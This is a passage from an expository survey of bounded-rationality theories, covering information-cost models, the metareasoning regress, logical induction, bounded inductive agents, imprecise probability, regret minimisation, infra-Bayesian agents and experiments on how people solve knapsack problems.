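The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to the human mind in resource-rational analysis. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026), this method builds on an older approach that explains mental processes as rational responses to a task, and adds the cost of cognitive resources to the agent's utility function. A researcher specifies the task, the operations a mind can perform and the cost of each, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do.

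For example, the person deciding whether a distant tree is a pine could draw relevant memories at random and go with the majority. If 70 per cent of those memories favour the right answer, the majority of 1, 3, 5 or 7 draws is right 70, 78, 84 or 87 per cent of the time. If a right answer adds 100 to utility and each draw subtracts 2, five draws are best, with an expected utility of 73.7. If each draw subtracts 5, one is best. The theory supposes that evolution or learning has already shaped the strategy, so the person does not have to do this calculation.

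### Paying to depart from habit

In the models of Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, the cost of a decision depends on how far it takes the agent from what it would have done without thinking. Let Q(*x*) be the probability that the agent chooses act *x* out of habit and P(*x*) the probability after deliberation. As Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain, the agent's P maximises a quantity they call free energy, after a similar one in physics:

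F(P) = Σ P(*x*)U(*x*) − (1/α) Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is an information cost, which is zero if the agent keeps to its habits and grows as it departs from them. A larger α reduces this cost. The optimal P(*x*) is proportional to Q(*x*) × e^(αU(*x*)), so deliberation multiplies each habitual probability by a factor that grows with utility.

Suppose the cook from the omelet example habitually uses the bowl 60 per cent of the time, the saucer 30 per cent and the bin 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk of rot, these acts have expected utilities of 90, 93.5 and 80.5.

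| α | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Expected utility | Information cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deliberation) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 91.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 93.3 | 0.9 |
| Infinite (free information) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 93.5 | 0 |

With α at 0.2, always using the saucer would have an information cost of 6.0. That would leave the cook with 87.5, less than habit alone would give.

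Ordinary expected utility maximisation is the limit in which information is free. A negative α makes the worst options the most probable, which can describe an opponent. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) give the environment a similar but separate parameter. When this parameter is zero, the agent values an uncertain prospect at its expected utility. When it is slightly negative, the agent subtracts an amount proportional to the variance, and at minus infinity the agent considers only the worst case.

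In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) derive the logarithm from assumptions about utility. They require utility to be a real number that depends only on the probability of a choice, rises with that probability, and adds up over stages. The corresponding cost also adds up, so narrowing eight equally likely options to one has three times the cost of narrowing two to one.

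An agent can choose with these probabilities without comparing every option. It draws an act at random from its habits and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the utility of the best act. If it rejects the act, it draws again. The cook would consider 1.7 acts on average when α is 0.2 and 3.1 when α is 1. The number of draws depends on how common good options are among the agent's habits, not on how many options there are.

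This method assumes that the agent knows U* and can quickly evaluate each act it draws. The information cost is also a poor measure of computing time in some problems. For example, two people who start with the same guesses about the factors of 82,717 and end with the right answer have the same information cost, even if one looked up the answer and the other searched for an hour.

The theories differ in what they maximise, over which set, and who does the maximising.

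| Theory | What is maximised | Over what set | Who maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type II rationality and metareasoning | Expected utility of the final act, minus the cost of thinking | Sequences of computations that end in an act | The agent, during the decision |
| Bounded optimality | Expected utility of everything that happens | Programs that a given machine can run | The designer |
| Costly computation | Expected utility of a program's output and complexity | Turing machines available to the agent | The agent, before it starts to compute |
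| Resource-rational analysis | Expected reward, minus cognitive cost | Strategies that a given mind can carry out | Evolution or learning, according to the researcher's model |
| Free energy | Expected utility, minus information cost | Probability distributions over acts | Nobody explicitly, if an interruption ends the deliberation |

### Deciding how to decide

Most drivers would need more than a minute to work out that the first minute with the map was worth 2.5 minutes. A driver who counts that time too must first decide whether to work it out, and that decision also takes thought. In 1967 Savage asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

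Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that finds it too hard to maximise U and decides to maximise U − C instead, where C is the cost of deliberation. Maximising this difference, U′, is another ordinary maximisation problem, with a cost of its own that the agent has left out. The economist John Conlisk described the same regress in a 1996 survey. If solving a problem takes resources, so does working out how best to solve it, and so on without end.

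An endless series of levels can take a finite amount of time. If each level took a tenth as long as the one below, a decision that needed one minute at the bottom would take 1.11 minutes altogether. But Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem typically gets harder at each higher level. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about planning programs. Reasoning about such a program takes time at most polynomial in the program's running time, but this is too long to ignore, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and reasoning about planning.

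In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman proved that, under certain conditions, one can collect all the levels into a single set of options so rich that a further level adds nothing new. A theorist can therefore consistently describe an agent as making choices that are optimal in its own view, including the choice of how to decide, but the proof doesn't give the agent a way to find those choices.

### A proof that calculating is never best

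In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz turns the exercise about left and right into a proof. Suppose going left has an expected utility of 10, going right has 8, and calculating first lowers either by 1. If the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that calculating will lead it to go left, calculating has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2. Whatever the probability, this cannot exceed 9, so going left immediately is better. The proof assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world. Schwarz thinks this is nearly always true, because the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

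The driver gained from calculating because the rough sum was evidence about the road. But all the figures were already on the map, so a logically omniscient driver, who would know everything the figures implied, would have gained nothing. Giving computations a positive value therefore means dropping the assumption of logical omniscience, which the standard theorems for expected utility rely on.

Schwarz considers two replies to the puzzle. The first is that calculating is a process for reaching a decision, so we should compare it with other processes, such as trusting one's instincts, rather than with going left. The agent would then have to choose a process, which restarts the regress. If the regress can stop somewhere, Schwarz sees no reason it can't stop at the first step, with an agent who simply goes left. In a comment below the post, he describes Halpern's models as a version of this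 first reply.

The second reply is that agents who need to calculate do not already know the answer. If they are unsure of their own probabilities and utilities, it is unclear how calculating would help. If they know these but not what follows from them, their beliefs are incoherent, and it is not obvious that they should maximise expected utility. Schwarz seems right to conclude that we need a good model of bounded agents before we can say when they should calculate. Halpern and Pass's impossible states are a start, but their agent still has coherent probabilities over those states, which a real agent would have to compute.

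### Ways to stop the regress

The simplest solution is to stop at a fixed level. A chess program can follow a rule about how far to look ahead without checking whether the rule is the best one. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) uses mathematical models to work out what share of its time an agent should spend on metareasoning, and finds that the best amount is sometimes little or none. Such rules are useful, but an agent that follows them has not shown that they maximise its expected utility.

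Another solution is to learn in advance how to allocate thinking time, as some language models do when they learn during training how long to reason. The method in *Learning to select computations* estimates the value of a computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate: the gain from taking one more step and the gain from learning everything. The true value lies between them, and the program learns from practice how to combine them. It came close to the best possible performance in tests of deciding when to stop, dividing effort between options, and planning.

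Russell and Subramanian give a guarantee for learned programs on their simple machine. If each learned method is within 0.02 of the best method with the same running time, and each estimate of a method's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum. This holds with high probability, provided that the environment does not change. Learning also takes time and involves mistakes, but the learner can make up for both over many later decisions.

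A designer can spread the time spent thinking over even more decisions. If it takes 100 hours to find a rule that saves a minute on each of a million journeys, the rule saves more than 16,000 hours. The designer still has to decide when to stop looking for a better rule, so the regress moves to the designer, who has more time. Evolution avoids the regress because natural selection involves no deliberation. But it selects only among variants that happen to arise, and it favours traits that helped reproduction in past environments, which may not serve what the agent values now.

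Ortega and colleagues offer a different solution, in which the agent never decides how long to think. It tries to maximise U and keeps improving its answer until something interrupts it at a moment it can't predict. An observer can describe the result as the maximum of U minus some cost, although the agent never considered that cost. This solution works well for people facing a deadline, but less well for the driver, who can leave at any time.

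In each of these solutions, someone or something uses a method without first calculating that it is the best one. The regress therefore refutes the claim that expected utility maximisation is the only practical decision procedure, if that means every step must come from an expected utility calculation. It is no objection to using the calculation for some steps, or to judging the result by expected utility.

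### Expected utility as a standard for designers

Bounded optimality is the strongest version of the defence because it requires only what the machine can do. It also fits the earlier results, since the greedy investor breaks the axioms but can still be running a better program than any tractable one that obeys them. A cook's habit or a satisficing rule could be bounded-optimal too.

The designer needs a utility function and probabilities for the environments, and mistakes in these can lead to a worse choice of program. Someone who expects letters to arrive every six seconds will install only the slow sorting method. If the deadline is actually equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the machine will score 0.45 instead of 0.52. Finding the best program can also be as hard as any problem in the previous section. In practice, designers compare the few programs they can think of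 and use expected utility to help choose among them.

### Is the claim now too weak to deny?

If habits, rules of thumb and snap judgments can all maximise expected utility once we count the cost of thinking, it may be hard to imagine behaviour that doesn't. This is the triviality objection again, since the cost of thinking gives us another way to make the theory fit whatever people do.

A model that counts the cost of thinking can explain opposite choices if nobody measures that cost, as one of Halpern and Pass's examples shows. When Harvard offered its staff new health plans, professors who already had a plan chose the new options much less often than newly hired professors did. Halpern and Pass explain that someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that studying the others is not worth the effort. In some cases the preference for the existing plan was even stronger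 when there were more alternatives, which they can explain by assuming that starting the analysis costs more when there are more plans. Both assumptions are plausible, but nobody measured either cost, and with other costs the same model would have fitted professors who switched.

The remedy is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour. If we count a minute the driver spends calculating as equal to a minute of travel, a driver who checks the exact total after the rough sum is making a mistake, and the theory could turn out to be wrong about what drivers do. Fixing the costs is easy for machines, whose running time and energy use we can measure, but the cost of people's mental effort is much harder to measure independently.

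As advice to designers, the claim is not trivial even when all the costs are known, because designers could judge programs by other standards. Take the three programs for sorting letters, and suppose the machine might face any of the three environments in the table. A designer who thinks the environments equally likely and maximises expected utility will install the slow method, which averages 0.50. The quick method averages 0.37 but never scores below 0.20, while the slow one can score 0.15. A designer with no basis for assigning probabilities to the environments might prefer the quick method for its better worst case. Both designers have fully counted the cost of thinking, so to show that the second is wrong, a defender of the claim has to return to the arguments for the axioms.

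## Theories of rational choice made for agents that cannot compute everything

An agent that takes into account the time and computation its thinking uses still maximises expected utility, with one more term in the sum. Other theorists have changed the requirements for rationality so that a computer with limited time could meet them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from uncertainty that thinking alone could remove. Someone who knows which program a computer is running may still not know what it will print, because working it out takes too long. Mathematical conjectures raise the same difficulty. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they had no rule for how much more.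 Standard probability theory cannot represent such degrees of confidence because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for a share in each statement and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and publishes them.

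Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. On day *n*, a trader receives all the prices so far and places an order, with its running time limited to a polynomial in *n*. The value of its shares depends on statements that nobody has proved yet, so we calculate that value in every scenario consistent with the theorems published by that day. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and scenarios, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

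A trader can make money without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the process has proved that at least one of two statements holds, but nobody can prove either one. If the prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and together they are worth at least $10. The forecaster with inconsistent probabilities for rain and snow lost money in the same way. By the Dutch book argument, even one guaranteed loss to any bookmaker is irrational, but logical induction rules out only unlimited losses to traders who compute quickly.

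Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this condition. It combines more and more traders into one firm, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements are true. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents, it is true and therefore too cheap. At any other price, it is false and therefore too expensive. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price. Because the trader has to switch gradually, it stops trading at some price close to 50 cents, where the market can settle.

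### Betting on a distant digit of pi

Suppose that on day *n* the market sets a price for the statement "digit number 2ⁿ of pi is a 7". The only known way to predict such a digit is to compute it, and every known method takes at least about 2ⁿ steps, which is too many for a polynomial-time trader once *n* is large.

Suppose the price on these days is always 15 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until the process has worked out that digit, and then sell another. It receives 15 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 5 cents per share on average. Its gains grow without limit, though it never has more than one unsettled bet. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. A logical inductor's price for the new digit must therefore approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sequence of statements that are quick to write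 down, provided that no efficient method can pick out a subset that is true more often or less often than the rest.

In the earlier example, a person who gave each possible digit a probability of 1/10 was certain to lose 90p to somebody who had looked up the answer. A logical inductor can also lose money this way, but only a limited number of times. A trader's program might contain the first million digits of pi, but they would help it with only the first 19 bets.

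The same criterion also makes the prices obey the rules of probability exactly in the limit. If a fast program lists theorems that are hard to prove, the inductor learns to price each new one close to $1, often long before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

All these guarantees concern the long run, which can be very long. Suppose the process takes 2^*N* days to establish digit number *N*. A trader who sells its first share on day 20 has to wait until day 1,048,576 to sell the second, and it sells the third on a day whose number has more than 315,000 digits. A cleverer trader would correct the price sooner, but no algorithm can calculate a deadline by which the price of any provable statement must be close to $1 and stay there. If one could, we could find out whether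 any statement is provable by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was still too low after the deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, which is impossible because no algorithm can settle provability for every statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their logical induction algorithm as "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. The algorithm also can't direct its computation to the question its user cares about, which is the task of metareasoning. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, as an ideal that might inspire practical methods, though unlike Solomonoff induction it is computable. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* points out that limiting traders to polynomial time is a convenience, and that one could define an inductor against exponential-time traders in the same way.

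*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a use for logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. Some earlier designs cooperate only if they can prove a suitable statement about the other program within a fixed limit on the proof search. An agent with a logical inductor could assign a probability to "the other program will cooperate" while still looking for a proof.

### Programs that promise rewards

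Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain that putting a logical inductor's probabilities into the expected utility formula fails because of the options the agent does not take. A bet on what an option would pay is called off if the agent chooses something else. If the market wrongly prices an option as terrible, the agent avoids it, and no trader can profit by correcting the mistake. AIXI had the same problem with the right-hand lever. Occasionally choosing at random would solve the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

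Their own theory does without probabilities. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. After each choice it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the theory does not define what the other options would have paid. The agent also estimates its reward each time. Its hypotheses are programs, such as all those that run within a certain time, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions:

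- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must either stop rejecting it or have a reason to reject it. To get a reason, the agent tests the hypothesis again and again by following its recommendation. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

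One of the paper's examples again uses pi. In round *t*, the agent chooses between a fixed sum, say 0.6, and a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should work out the digit, which doesn't help if the calculation takes too long.

One hypothesis recommends the fixed sum and predicts a reward of 0.6. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must earn at least 0.6 on average. The unpredictable digits average only 0.5, so it has to take the fixed sum in nearly every round. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts 0.9, which overestimates the reward by an average of 0.4 per test, or about 40 in total after 100 tests. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis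 occasionally, but the tests can become so rare that they do not affect its average reward.

Suppose the fixed sum is only 0.3, and a hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, which is 0.01 more than promised. The agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, or others that promise 0.499 or 0.4999, so it learns to take the digit. In both cases the agent ends up choosing the option with the higher expected reward, although it never multiplies a probability by a utility.

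### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so it can eventually bid again. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) treats this theory and logical induction as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that nobody can consistently beat the market.

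The allowances can make the agent slow to learn. In the paper's sample schedule, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Allowances over the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3, which limits the agent's average overestimate in those rounds to 0.012. But if a reliable hypothesis keeps bidding 0.5, hypothesis number 1,000 must save more than 0.5 to outbid it, which takes a number of rounds with over 200,000 digits. Replacing *n* with √*n* in the schedule reduces the wait to about 63 billion rounds, but raises the limit on the average overestimate over the first 1,000 rounds to 0.10.

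The agent must have slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it ran within their time limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis.

Two further theorems guarantee a minimum average reward. If a fast program can identify an option whose reward is always at least some known amount, the agent eventually averages at least that amount. The agent also eventually averages at least the mean reward of an option whose rewards look random to any fast program, provided the means are quick to calculate. The theory thus derives a role for expected reward without instructing the agent to maximise it. However, it assumes that rewards are numbers that one can add and average, so it gives no independent argument for having a utility function.

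The last main theorem concerns two such agents playing a game against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma they can learn to cooperate, which agents using the usual learning rules cannot. The criterion permits this because it does not require an agent's tests to be representative. An agent may test the advice to defect only in rounds when the other agent also defects, so defecting in those tests never earns the payoff the advice predicted. However, the two agents can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than it can guarantee itself, so the theorem predicts little about how they will play.

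Oesterheld and colleagues can build their agent for any list of hypotheses, whereas a bounded-optimal program may be impossible to find. But their agent may choose badly for its first million rounds and still meet the criterion.

### When no single probability seems right

Some theorists reject the use of a single probability function because they think an agent's evidence is often too thin to support exact numbers. This objection has little to do with computation. Imprecise probability theory instead represents the agent's beliefs with a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens this set to a committee in which each member has precise opinions and the whole committee represents what the agent believes.

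Suppose a farmer knows only that the chance of a wet season is between 10 and 60 per cent. Planting rice has a utility of 100 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Planting millet has a utility of 30 in either, and planting half the field with each has a utility of 65 in a wet season and 15 in a dry one.

| Crop | Expected utility at 10% | At 35% | At 60% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
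| Rice | 10 | **35** | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Millet | 30 | 30 | 30 | **30** | 30 |
| Half and half | 20 | 32.5 | 45 | 20 | **15** |

A farmer who takes the midpoint probability, 35 per cent, and maximises expected utility plants rice. A farmer who follows the maximin rule, which maximises the worst case, plants millet. Regret is the amount by which a crop's expected utility falls short of the best crop's at the same probability. A farmer who minimises the largest possible regret plants half rice and half millet.

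Maximin violates the independence axiom. Suppose another crop has a utility of 100 in a dry season and 0 in a wet one, so its lowest expected utility is 40. A farmer who tosses a coin to choose between this crop and rice has an expected utility of 50 whatever the weather. Maximin therefore ranks the coin toss above both crops, which expected utility maximisation never does. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule in 1989 from axioms that include a weaker form of independence.

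When a person minimises the largest regret, their ranking of the options can change with which options are available. Suppose the farmer has no millet seed and so cannot plant only millet, but can still plant half and half by buying the millet half as a ready-sown plot. The largest regret becomes 10 for rice and 15 for half and half, so the farmer switches to planting only rice, even though planting only millet was not the farmer's original choice.

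The committee can also return several options and leave the final choice to someone else. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) develops rules that do this while limiting the number of options returned.

A very wide committee may be unable to learn. Rinard makes this objection in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* to people who respond to a lack of evidence by spreading their probability over the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the cook's committee contains every probability of rot strictly between 0 and 1. A smell multiplies each member's odds by eight, but the new probabilities still cover the whole range. If the committee instead starts with the range from 5 to 20 per cent, a smell moves it to between 30 and 67 per cent. The narrower committee learns, but somebody has to choose its limits, which is much the same difficulty as choosing a prior.

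Using a committee doesn't make the calculations easier. The farmer only has to check the two ends of the range, but in larger problems the agent may need a separate calculation for every extreme member of the committee. An ordinary Bayesian is a committee of one, so the hardness results for Bayesian updating also apply to any method that works for all committees.

### Regret in repeated decisions

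Computer scientists mostly use regret to judge methods that make many decisions. Regret is how much less total reward a method earns than the best single option, or the best policy on a list, would have earned over the same rounds. A good method's average regret per round tends to zero for any sequence of events, so the guarantee needs no prior.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's algorithm Hedge is a simple example. It picks an option at random, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward that option would have earned so far. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten options and 10,000 rounds, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. It needs little computation in this case because it updates only ten numbers after each round, but a list of 2⁶⁰ plans would need 2⁶⁰ weights unless the plans have structure that allows a shortcut.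 Related methods have produced strong poker programs.

Low regret can also mean little if every option on the list is bad. Oesterheld and colleagues also object that minimising regret can reduce the reward an agent gets. In their adversarial offer, option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and otherwise nothing. This is a problem for a logically omniscient agent, because whichever option it knows it will choose, the other gives a higher reward.

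An agent that always takes A earns 0.5 per round, but B would have earned it 1 every time, so its regret is 0.5. An agent that alternates between A and B has a regret of only 0.25, the lowest possible without randomising, but it also earns only 0.25. The proposed agent learns to take A, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for A is always correct. If the agent can randomise in a way its environment can't predict, choosing A with probability 0.5 reduces its regret to zero and earns 0.5 on average, but choosing A with probability 0.75 would earn 0.56. A defender of regret can reply that few environments work like this, which is a fair point about the weather but a weaker one about an opponent who is trying to predict the agent.

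### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with misspecification, the problem faced by the cook who became certain of a false hypothesis about the new supplier's eggs. Any real environment is too complicated for an agent to describe completely, especially if it contains other agents. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes only part of the environment, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest.

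Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first learning agent of this kind (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It holds a set of probability measures and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent still counts the reward it would have expected in them, as a fixed amount. Without this amount, the observation could change which measure looks worst and lead the agent to abandon a plan it had good reason to make. With only one measure in the set, the rule is the same as Bayesian updating, and the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four test problems.

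In one experiment, the agent knew only that arm 1 of a gambling machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps to trick the agent. It always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if arm 1 had seemed to pay more for a long time. A Bayesian agent could do worse if its prior favoured arm 1, but Aryal and colleagues note that a uniform prior also favours arm 2.

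A second experiment shows the trade-off more clearly. One arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7, and the other did so with a probability of 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the agent occasionally lost 1,000 when it chose the first arm. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign any probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the option with the highest expected reward.

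| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule protected the agent against a bad prior but did no better than a good one. In mostly safe worlds, it led to much higher regret because the agent kept avoiding the better arm.

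Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize. The agent took only the first box whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make this more profitable. But the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs were known, so the worst case did not affect the agent's choice. It maximised expected reward over policies, assuming that the prediction depends on the policy.

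### Is planning for the worst cheaper to compute?

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, show that it is cheap only in special cases. A learner repeatedly chooses an option, and the true hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions for the outcome. An adversary picks one of them each time. Let V* be the expected reward that the best option guarantees under the true hypothesis, whatever the adversary does. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is

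R = *T* × V* − (expected total reward).

This is an easier target than matching the best option in hindsight. On the two-armed machine, an average of 0.4 would count as zero regret even if arm 1 would have paid 0.7.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already shown that regret can be kept proportional to √*T* for a large class of these problems, but gave no fast algorithm. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the regret bounds to a wider class without addressing computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time method for problems where the options and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations connect each option with its possible average outcomes. They first proved a bound of about *T*^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved it to about √*T*. For *T* = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring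 constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound on regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

Either of two small changes makes the problem NP-hard: replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), or replacing the ball of options with a general shape with flat faces. Finding the option with the best worst case is then NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis and has nothing to learn. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that option is easy but learning is still hard.

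The usual alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and try to do about as well as the best policy on a list. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this is often even harder. Many prediction problems that are tractable when the truth is among the hypotheses become intractable when it may not be.

### Which readings of the claim these theories contradict

Logical induction is a theory of belief, not a rule for choosing, so it is not an alternative to expected utility. But it contradicts the view that a rational agent's probabilities must be coherent at every moment. This weakens the case for describing real agents as if they maximised expected utility, since a logical inductor's prices on any given day may not fit any probability function.

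Bounded inductive rationality contradicts the claim that expected utility maximisation is the only practical decision procedure, because its agent decides by holding auctions and checking promises. The standard for evaluating the agent is almost the same, though. The agent succeeds by earning a high average reward, and on lotteries whose expected rewards are quick to calculate, it eventually does about as well as an expected utility maximiser. Hedge, too, is a rival procedure but hardly a rival standard. Its guarantee holds for every sequence of events, and therefore on average under any prior, so a designer who maximises expected utility can readily install it.

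Maximin and minimax regret replace expected utility as the standard for evaluating choices. The farmers in the table would disagree about what to plant even with unlimited computing power, because they disagree about whether a rational agent must have a single probability for a wet season. That is a dispute about the axioms, and limits on computation do not settle it. Kosoy and Pathak's results also give no general reason to prefer worst-case rules as a way to save computation.

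A defender of expected utility can still try to justify these rules under the designer's standard, by choosing the agent with the lowest expected regret. If we treat the medians in the trap experiment as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent has lower expected regret than the Bayesian with a 1 per cent prior when the chance of facing the mostly risky setting is above about 6 per cent. But the designer needs a probability for that setting to make the comparison, and people usually adopt a worst-case rule because they lack one.

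## Experiments with people and tests of simple rules on data

The hardness theorems describe the worst case, so they do not show how people handle the problems they actually meet. Economists and psychologists have studied this by watching people work on hard problems in the laboratory and by testing simple rules against optimising methods on real data. These studies can show what limited agents do and what works well in the settings tested. But an experimenter needs a standard to call a choice a mistake, and in most of these studies the standard is the highest payoff or the highest expected utility.

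### Packing a knapsack

In the 0–1 knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives an example with ten items and a weight limit of 265.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
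| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The greedy method takes the items in order of value per unit of weight, which is their order in the table, and packs each one that still fits. It packs items 1 to 5, worth 322, and has 42 units of weight left, one too few for item 9. The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Getting close is easy, because someone who packs item 7 first and then continues greedily reaches 367, but the greedy method reaches 375 only if someone has already packed items 2, 5 and 8.

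In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) paid 20 people to work on eight problems of this type, with two attempts of up to four minutes at each. Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent expected from trying sets at random. Their sets were worth 97.4 per cent of the best on average, compared with 85.3 per cent for a randomly filled knapsack. Each attempt paid up to $4 in proportion to the value packed, so missing the best set cost about 17 cents on average.

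The researchers measured difficulty by the number of items a person must pick correctly before the greedy method completes the best set, which is 3 in the example. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems where this number was 0, but only 7 per cent solved those where it was 4. The small sample is less of a concern because an earlier experiment with 124 people and the same problems had found the same pattern. *Not so smart?* (2023) reused the eight problems to test stimulant drugs, which made people try harder but less effectively. The pattern is not limited to knapsack problems. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, used general measures of hardness to predict both accuracy and time spent in three different tasks.

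Participants usually began by packing items with a high value for their weight, then swapped items to look for improvements. They rarely reconsidered items they had packed early, so a bad start tended to spoil the attempt. They also tried very different combinations from one another. Each person tried only 3.6 per cent of the possible combinations on average, but the 20 together tried 42.1 per cent. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2 per cent missed it on the second, so at least some had not recognised it as the best.

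People in this experiment did not choose as if maximising the payoff, even though the problems were small and the payoff was explicit. They still earned nearly all the money on offer with the methods they used. An economist who assumed optimal choice would therefore make poor predictions of which items they packed, but quite good predictions of their earnings.

### Do people ration their effort?

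According to the theories that account for the time and effort of thinking, a person should stop searching when the expected gain from another minute no longer justifies that time and effort. Murawski and Bossaerts found that the average gain from further moves soon dropped to zero, but participants continued well past that point. Participants almost never used the full four minutes, so continuing must have had some drawback for them. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that this behaviour violates a basic principle of economics.

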